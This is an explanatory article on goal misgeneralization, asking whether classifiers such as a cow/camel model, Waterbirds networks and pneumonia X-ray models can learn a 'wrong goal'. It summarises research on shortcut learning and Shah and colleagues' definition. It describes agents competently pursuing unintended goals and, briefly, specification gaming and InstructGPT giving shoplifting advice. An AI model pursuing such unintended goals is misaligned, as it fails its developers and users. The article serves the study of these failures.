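# Can a classifier have the wrong goal? Goal misgeneralization in supervised and other non-agentic models

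## What goal misgeneralization means and why classifiers are a disputed case

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine learning model keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The model does well in training, and all the feedback it receives there is correct. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in agents, which are systems that take a series of actions in an environment. Many models are not agents and simply return a label or a number for an input such as a photograph or an email. These models fail in ways that look similar, but researchers disagree about whether those failures count as goal misgeneralization.

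The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent got past the enemies and obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

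Further tests narrow down what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall to find out whether it was heading right or for the wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" fits its behavior better than "go to the wall". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin and found that the agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been picking up coins by bumping into them. In the original experiment, though, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it there. The failure is fairly easy to prevent once someone has thought of it. Langosco and colleagues' agents did far better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

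*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports results on real photographs that are consistent with this. A commercial labelling service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 on a cow photograph taken in an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside, though the labels alone do not prove that missing grass was the reason.

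In both examples, the model learned to follow something that coincided with the right answer throughout training (the right-hand end of the level, the grass), and it kept following it when the two no longer coincided. Most people who hear about the coin would say that the agent had the wrong goal, but far fewer would say so of the network that missed the cow.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

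A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. To train a supervised classifier, developers use a set of examples, each with a label giving the answer they count as right. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels and expresses this as a single number. In the simplest case, the loss is the share of examples the model gets wrong. Training adjusts the numbers in the model to reduce the loss.

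In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number meant to be high when things go the way the designers want. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. The agent's actions also affect what it observes next. For example, a jump in CoinRun puts the character on a different part of the level. A classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph it sees next. Models that return a label, score or prediction and do not themselves choose a series of actions are non-agentic.

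Loss and reward measure only a model's outputs on the training examples. Suppose that in a set of training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model can sort these photographs without error by either the shape of the animal or the color of the ground. The loss is zero in both cases, so the data give no reason to prefer the rule the designers intended. Similarly, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level in CoinRun.

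The difference appears only under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. (Researchers call the new data "out of distribution".) In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call decision rules "shortcuts" if they do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions. The word also refers to the feature such a rule relies on, which is grass in this case.

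A model can learn an unintended goal even when all its training labels are correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained on such labels, which might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they can give different predictions on adversarial code, where the engineer can be wrong.

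### Lost skills, faulty feedback and wrong goals

The term "goal misgeneralization" is meant to cover only some of the ways models fail under distribution shift. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world. During training, a partner visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, because the agent was no longer competent. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered past obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the partner and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though it could observe them. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent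 was still competent but pursued the wrong goal.

The second outcome was also worse. An agent that acts at random in this world usually gets a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the bad partner ended up well below zero. Researchers who worry about powerful AI systems care about the distinction because incompetence leads to accidents, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal can reach what Langosco and colleagues call "arbitrarily bad states".

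Goal misgeneralization differs from having a faulty training signal, a problem that the literature discusses as reward misspecification, goal misspecification or specification gaming. In that problem, the designers reward the wrong thing and the model learns it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the unwanted behavior scores on the measure that the developers used in training. It scores well if the signal was faulty and badly if the goal misgeneralized. The agent that runs past the coin scores badly, and so does the cow classifier, since a beach photograph with the correct label "cow" raises its loss.

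*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can be present at once. It can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. This language model, which its developers had tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful questions in training, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the feedback was wrong and this is not a case of goal misgeneralization.

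Telling a lost skill from a wrong goal is even harder when the model is a classifier. Without its supposed goal, the coin agent still has plenty of skill, since it can jump, dodge and find its way. It is less clear what skill the cow classifier has left. Shah and colleagues, who discuss several image classifiers of this kind, name "image feature detection" as the capability that survives, which is fair but not very informative. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a skin-lesion classifier that learned to associate rulers in the picture with malignant tumors. The same outputs make the classifier competent if its goal is to spot rulers and incompetent if its job is to predict malignancy.

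Langosco and colleagues concede that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, and they cite this as an advantage of studying agents. An agent's capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward, so a researcher can study each separately. A classifier's task does not come already divided in this way.

Whether developers attribute a failure to a wrong goal or to lost competence can also affect what they do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the consequences of an action and one that predicts the reward that will follow. If the reward part is biased, improving the other part makes matters worse because the policy plans more competently toward the wrong goal. A remedy for lost competence can therefore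 be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong. A classifier may or may not have counterparts to these two parts.

### What exactly is in dispute

Everyone agrees that a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows will miss cows on beaches, and that this is a failure of generalization that correct labels did not prevent. The disagreement is about whether the classifier has a "wrong goal". The phrase might be literally true, as it would be of a person who set out to find meadows instead of cows. It might be a useful way of speaking that helps people predict or prevent errors without implying anything about the model's internals. Or it might be a mistake, because only agents have goals and a classifier is a function from pictures to labels.

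The literal reading is hard to establish even for agents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* points out that researchers have observed only how the systems in the published examples behave, and don't know what goals, if any, the systems have learned. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem with a definition that doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or to desire to pursue one. If the term requires no more than this definition does, the coin agent's advantage over the cow classifier as an example of goal misgeneralization is smaller than it seemed.

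Three non-agentic models will serve as test cases. The cow classifier is the simplest, since its output is a label that need not have any further effect. A spam filter differs slightly because its output determines which messages reach the reader. Suppose its developers trained it on mail in which nearly every spam message contained a web link and almost no honest message did. The filter may learn to block links, so that it stops a colleague's message linking to a shared document and lets through a fraudulent message with no link. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests a method for training text classifiers to discard such shortcuts, using training sets that deliberately vary the strength of the misleading correlation.

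The third case is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, developers train a model to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, and the scores then serve as the reward for training another system. If the better answer was usually also the longer one, the reward model may learn to score answers by length. It takes no actions itself, but the other system then learns to produce what it wrongly rewards. This is a candidate for goal misgeneralization only if the people's judgments were sound. If they preferred answers because they were long, the training signal itself was faulty.

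Researchers' work suggests four main answers to whether a classifier can have the wrong goal. The broadest is that any learned function can show goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues define the term this way, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) tell a general audience in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the failure can occur with "any learning system". A narrower answer includes only agents that act over time. Langosco and colleagues give a definition of this type, although they also note that the failure can resemble what happens when supervised models use unreliable features. A stricter answer still includes only models that search internally, comparing possible outputs or plans against a criterion represented inside them. The fourth answer is that the classifier has learned a wrong concept of "cow", rather than a wrong goal. Beery and colleagues described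 the problem similarly when they suspected that vision algorithms matched patterns by rote instead of forming "visual concepts".

The choice between these answers has some practical consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, describes research that tries to separate predictive ability from agency. The aim is to build non-agentic systems that people can trust by design and use as an extra layer of oversight over agents. If goal misgeneralization can affect pure predictors, removing agency does not by itself solve the problem. Even if it can't, these predictors may still take shortcuts, and people who rely on them for oversight would have to worry about those shortcuts without calling them goal misgeneralization.

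### How existing definitions are worded

Public discussion of goal misgeneralization goes back to at least 2016, under various other names. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure" and then adopted the current term, which Rohin Shah had proposed.

Most later texts define goal misgeneralization in terms of agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) refer to policies, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to reinforcement-learning agents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) starts with "the AI system" but then classes the failure as an AI agent's. This wording is weaker evidence against counting classifiers than it looks, because these works are about agents, and defining a term for one case does not exclude others.

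The nearest thing to an official definition is in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It defines goal misgeneralization as a training failure in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training examples but "generalises incorrectly" to new data. The entry uses "AI system" rather than "AI agent", which has its own entry in the glossary. The glossary also doesn't restrict "AI" to agents. Its entry for narrow AI gives classifying animal species as an example, which is very nearly the cow classifier's task.

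So the definition presupposes a goal but not an agent, and the glossary does not define "goal". Whether the definition covers the cow classifier depends on whether the reader thinks a classifier can learn a goal. The definition also omits a condition that both Shah and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues require, which is that the system remRemains competent after the shift. Without that condition, it is hard to distinguish goal misgeneralization from out-of-distribution failure, which the glossary defines separately as a failure to perform the intended function on unfamiliar inputs.

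The explanatory box in the body of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to both sides. It says that a model may "draw incorrect general lessons from its training data", which describes the grass rule well. But it presents this as one way a model comes to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and its example is the agent that ran past the coin.

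## How a classifier comes to rely on grass instead of cow

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, and only the animal's shape and the ground's color matter. There are then four possible kinds of photograph, but the training data contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. Since the labels don't determine the answer for cows on sand or camels on grass, four rules fit the data without error. A classifier could go by the animal's shape, go by the ground's color, answer "cow" if either property points to a cow, or answer "cow" only if both do.

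One correctly labelled photograph of a cow on sand eliminates the ground rule and the rule that requires both properties. The shape rule and the "either" rule survive, but they label camels on grass differently. Real photographs come in many more kinds, and each kind missing from the training set doubles the number of rules that fit. When the training data don't contain enough information to pick out one rule, researchers call the problem underspecification.

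Which rule a trained model follows depends on the design of the network, the random numbers it starts from, the length of training and any penalty the developers put on complicated solutions. Together, these factors give the training procedure an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some rules more readily than others. If a large green patch is easier to learn than a cow's outline, which changes with every pose, training will tend to produce a classifier that relies on grass.

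For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' predictions, researchers added ten artificial features to a dataset. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both and therefore useless. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests (models that take a vote among many decision trees) until they had pairs with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. A developer who looked only at the validation scores could not have told which model was better. Because the researchers searched for such pairs, the experiment shows that these pairs exist but not that they are common.

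### A worked example

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the training data contain exceptions to it. Suppose a training set has photographs of 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 95% of them right. One that identifies the animal but is wrong 8% of the time, perhaps because some animals are far away or half hidden, gets 92%. If training minimizes errors and can produce only these two classifiers, it will produce the one that uses the ground, even though every label is correct.

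Suppose the proportions reverse, so that 475 of the cows stand on sand and 475 of the camels on grass. The grass rule now gets 50 photographs right, and the animal rule still gets 920.

| Rule | Training data (95% of animals on their usual ground) | Even split (50%) | Reversed data (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Animal rule | 92% | 92% | 92% |

If a share *q* of the animals stand on their usual ground, the grass rule's accuracy is *q*. The animal rule's accuracy is 1 − *e* on any ground, where *e* is its error rate. The grass rule therefore does better in training whenever animals on unusual ground are rarer than the animal rule's mistakes. In this example, the animal rule would do better only if more than 40 of each 500 animals stood on unusual ground.

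A score of 5% is evidence that the classifier follows a coherent rule, because it is far below what guessing would produce. Labelling the 1,000 photographs by tossing a coin would get about 500 right, give or take 16 or so, and giving every photograph the same label would get exactly 500. To get only 50 right, a classifier has to respond to something in the photographs that varies systematically with the correct answer. Swapping its two labels would give 95% accuracy. The score doesn't identify the rule, though, since relying on anything else that reversed along with the ground, such as the color of the light, would also produce 5%.

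A classifier that scores no better than chance may still be following a coherent rule. When backgrounds are evenly split, the grass rule scores 50%, the same as guessing. A researcher can tell the two apart only by scoring cows on grass and cows on sand separately. The grass rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, whereas guessing gets about half of each group right.

*Why Should I Trust You?* contains a real case that resembles this calculation. The researchers trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup postings into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The postings included headers and author names that were very informative within the dataset but meaningless outside it. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out postings, while a second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these features by hand, scored 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects,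 however, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. A developer who went by the held-out score would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The original still scored a little above chance on those pages, as one would expect if the misleading features were mostly absent from them rather than associated with the wrong class.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

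The clearest evidence comes from datasets in which researchers planted the shortcut. The best-known example, also from *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. The researchers deliberately picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple model on features from an early layer of an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose. This is not evidence that ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on snow, because the training set was tiny and the shortcut had no exceptions.

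The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for its predictions. After they saw which parts of each photograph had driven the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Even people trained in machine learning often failed to work out the rule from the predictions alone.

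Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a larger dataset called Waterbirds that closely resembles the cow and camel example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird was split equally between the two backgrounds. The researchers reported accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and an average weighted to match the training proportions.

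They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on these images in several ways:

| Training method | Average test accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits all training images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Worst-group training, stopped after one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

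The network whose training stopped after one pass came closest in these experiments to a pure background rule, which would average 95% and score zero on the worst group. Its 6.7% in a single group is harder to interpret than the 5% in the worked example, because a classifier that always answered "landbird" would get every waterbird wrong. But landbirds make up only about 77% of the training images, so that classifier would average about 77%, far below the network's 93.8%. The network was therefore distinguishing between images, largely by their backgrounds.

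With longer training, the network labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but it still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. It may have memorized the few training images of waterbirds on land while still using the background to classify new images. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, even when the training set contains examples that contradict the shortcut.

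The last method in the table minimizes the loss for whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all images. With the same data and network, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 6.7% to 86.0%, so the images alone did not determine the background rule. The method needs each training image to be labeled with its group, so someone must already suspect the shortcut, just as someone had to think of moving the coin in CoinRun.

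Classifiers also learn these shortcuts from data that nobody has rearranged. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, among whom blond men were rare. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, using data in which words like "never" and "nothing" were much more common in contradictions. Its average accuracy was 82.5%, and its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

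### Shortcuts in medical images and camera traps

In real applications, researchers usually don't know the shortcut beforehand, and a classifier rarely relies on it alone. The most thorough investigation of such a case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model could therefore do well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images by working out where each came from.

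The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking images by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test data. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same data but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions would have been enough.

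The pneumonia network seems to have learned about as much about pneumonia as networks trained on only one hospital, as well as learning the hospital cue. This shortcut inflated its test score more than it damaged its ability to detect pneumonia. When all the test images came from one hospital, the cue could not help, and the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, close to the single-hospital networks' 0.802 and 0.750. In Indiana, it scored somewhat higher than those networks, though the difference may be chance.

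Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by drawing new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is good evidence that the network used the hospital cue when that cue helped predict pneumonia. The fall is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

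The labels in this study were also open to doubt. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. This makes the study a weaker example of a classifier failing despite correct feedback.

In a similar case from dermatology, the cue was surgical ink rather than the ruler mentioned earlier. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each with 130 pigmented lesions, to examine the effect of gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The markings raised the classifier's melanoma scores and led it to flag more harmless moles, as the medical news site Healio reported in *avoid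 skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019). A natural explanation is that doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, so ink went with melanoma in the training images, but the change in scores alone doesn't establish that cause.

Beery and colleagues, known for their example of a cow on a beach, tested a classifier on photos of wild animals. They used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat) in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new ones. The species and the region stayed the same, but the backgrounds changed. The classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Each location has its own mix of species, so the background could have helped the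 classifier at familiar locations and misled it at new ones.

Cropping the images to the animal tests this idea, because it removes most of the background. Errors fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background mattered. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, and some of that difference may come from unfamiliar lighting, viewpoints and cameras. The overall figures don't separate errors caused by relying on the background from errors in recognizing the animal itself. *WildIng* (2026) combines the images with photographs from the African savanna to test classifiers on a change of continent.

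### How hard it is to identify the learned rule

Researchers can find out which cue a classifier uses by testing it on images where two cues point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with shape and texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their answers from small neighboring regions of an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Using software that repaints one picture in the style of another, they made 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then chose one of 16 categories for each image.

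Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with only 22.1% for ResNet-50. For three other networks, the figure was between 17.2% and 42.9%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognize.

The training data help explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, and the correct label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Much of the dataset can therefore be classified without overall shape. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The same network can thus learn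 to rely on either texture or shape, depending on whether texture predicts the label in its training data.

For several years, many researchers considered it established that these networks were biased toward texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test itself pushed the networks toward texture and the people toward shape. The supposed texture still contained colors and pieces of outline. It also covered both the object and the background, so each picture contained more of it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to look for shapes.

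Burgert and colleagues also argue that a classifier may follow texture over shape when the two conflict only because the texture is more conspicuous in those pictures, so the test doesn't show that the classifier depends on texture in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they blurred fine surface detail but kept the edges. In other tests they removed the color, or suppressed shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling large squares disrupts only the overall outline, while shuffling small ones also breaks up parts such as wheels or ears.

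A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when the texture was weakened, but only 28% when the small squares were shuffled. People kept 76% after the shuffling. This suggests that the network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, rather than texture. More modern training raised the network's result on shuffled images from 28% to 62%. A version of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures paired with captions, kept 76% on them, the same as people.

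This method has weaknesses too, several of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Blurring leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges that could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some of the modern networks had also trained on pictures with distortions like those in the test, which may have helped them. Part of the disagreement is over how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues count pieces of outline as shape. A network that responds to such pieces would therefore look texture-biased on one test and shape-biased on the other.

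Both tests support the conclusion that older image networks used an object's overall outline less than people do, but they don't establish the precise rule such a network follows. That matters when describing a classifier's wrong goal, because "it goes by texture" was a widely accepted description of these networks until a different test gave a different answer. The same caution applies to backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which examines 18 versions of CLIP, argues that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds may reflect confusion between similar categories, and that high accuracy does not prove that a model is using the object.

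### Shortcuts in current vision-language models

Most of these experiments are old, and their networks are small by present standards. Current vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, learn from enormous and varied collections of data instead of one labelled set for one task. Recent work suggests that this variety doesn't fully prevent them from relying on misleading correlations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of their failures to objects that frequently appear with particular backgrounds in training, and *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses edited images to measure how often a model misidentifies what is present because certain objects usually occur together.

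Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the most informative measurements, in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to look for errors that could come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each candidate, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it, and kept the question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 questions.

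All 15 models tested did worse on these questions than random guessing, which would have scored 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, scored 29.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. By the reasoning in the worked example, scores this low mean that something was drawing the models to particular wrong answers.

The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They used questions GPT-4o had already got wrong, so its score of 15.3% is not very informative. But o3 was not used to select the questions, and it still scored below chance. The newly generated images with the misleading features are a somewhat fairer test. On these, o3 scored 50.0% and GPT-4o 47.0%, which is above chance but more than 35 percentage points below their results on ordinary questions. Developers have since replaced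 the models in this study, so the exact figures describe the state of the field in early 2025.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to watch for misleading features, describe them and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the 124 questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%. GPT-4o was evidently more able to interpret the images than its first answers showed, though even with the warning it did little better than guessing.

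Additional training helped much more. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, on generated images that contained misleading features, then tested it on questions with misleading features it had not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Unlike the remedies for Waterbirds and CoinRun, this method did not require anyone to know in advance which shortcut would matter in the test. But overall performance fell by 14%. Umbrellas do usually mean rain, so a model that learns to discount such cues gets some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

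## The definition that includes classifiers

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that did not assume reinforcement learning or any particular internal machinery. They start from a learned function that maps each input to an output. A classifier maps a photograph to a label, and an agent maps what it has observed so far to its next action. The coin agent and the cow classifier are therefore the same kind of mathematical object, so anything that separates them has to come from a later part of the definition.

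Training then selects one function from a large family by how well it scores on the training data. Two functions can both score well there and still differ in the test setting, as the grass rule and the animal rule do. They also differ when one of them simply stops working in new conditions. To separate goal misgeneralization from that kind of failure, Shah and colleagues define what it means for a model to have a capability and for its behavior to fit a goal.

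A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there with little effort compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the model a little further on a small amount of data. A model can therefore have a capability that its current behavior doesn't show. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional and hope someone will find a better one.

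A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if an observer can view it as solving the corresponding task, meaning the model already does the task well without any tuning. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it. Its behavior can also fit several goals at once, as the coin agent's did in training, where it fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

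Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is inconsistent with that task and consistent with some other task. Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they would call it a capability failure if the model could not do the task.

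Shah and colleagues chose the examples for their paper by slightly different standards from those in the definition. The model had to keep capabilities "visibly" in the new setting, whereas capabilities that appear only after tuning satisfy the definition. There also had to be a "non-trivial" task on which the model scored close to the optimum. They don't explain what makes a task trivial, although the definition depends heavily on that word to avoid the objection that any function has some goal.

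### A model with three adjustable numbers

Shah and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program that books flights for a user called Alice. It uses no neural network or reinforcement learning. The program scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0), then books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce Alice's past choices.

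Alice's true preferences correspond to the weights [−1, −5, −3], for cost, stops and night in that order. She dislikes expense, dislikes night flights more, and dislikes stops most of all. The program happens to learn [1, −5, 2], as if she enjoyed paying more and flying at night. The training data consist of two lists of three flights:

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with intended weights | Score with learned weights |
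|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| List 1, alternative | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| List 1, alternative | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| List 2, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| List 2, alternative | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| List 2, alternative | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights put Alice's choice first in both lists. The weights for cost, stops and night are *c*, *s* and *n*. Her choices imply four comparisons, two of which give the same condition, so *s* must be no greater than each of 3*c*, *n* − *c* and *n* + *c*. These limits are −3, −2 and −4 for the intended weights, and 3, 1 and 3 for the learned weights. Since *s* is −5 in both cases, all the conditions hold.

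Many different weights fit the data because Alice chose the only non-stop flight in each list. A strong enough dislike of stops explains both choices, whether she likes or hates expense and night flights. The error appears once the program has to choose between two non-stop flights. Suppose one costs 4 and leaves by day, and the other costs 9 and leaves at night. The intended weights give −4 and −12, so Alice would want the day flight, but the learned weights give 4 and 11, so the program books the night flight. In Shah and colleagues' own test case, the program also books the flight Alice would like least.

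The capability requirement is easy to check here. Shah and colleagues assume that quick tuning means setting the three weights by hand, though they call the general question of what counts as quick tuning thorny. The program is capable of serving Alice, because someone could enter [−1, −5, −3], and of always booking the most expensive flight, with weights of [1, 0, 0]. It isn't capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that records them. Its behavior in the test fits the learned weights and not the intended ones, so the failure meets the whole definition. The behavior also fits countless nearby weights, such as [0.999, −5, 2], so the definition identifies a set of goals rather than one.

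The program is non-agentic, since it returns one item from a list much as a classifier returns one label, so a non-agentic model can satisfy the wide definition. But the program also contains an explicit measure of how good each flight is and uses it to compare flights. Someone who thinks a goal is real only if the model searches internally could accept this example and still reject the cow classifier.

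### Four image classifiers

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers directly. They write that the problem of spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and they list four cases from earlier research:

| Case | What the intended goal is to detect | What the misgeneralized goal is to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Tumors | Rulers |
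| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | The hospital an image came from |
| Faces | Criminality | Smiling |
| Wolves and huskies | Wolves | Snow |

The wolf classifier is the simplest to check against the definition. Its labels were correct, and snow matched them in every training photograph but not in later ones. *Why Should I Trust You?* showed students ten of the classifier's predictions, including one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. The classifier got only those two wrong, so all ten predictions matched whether snow was present.

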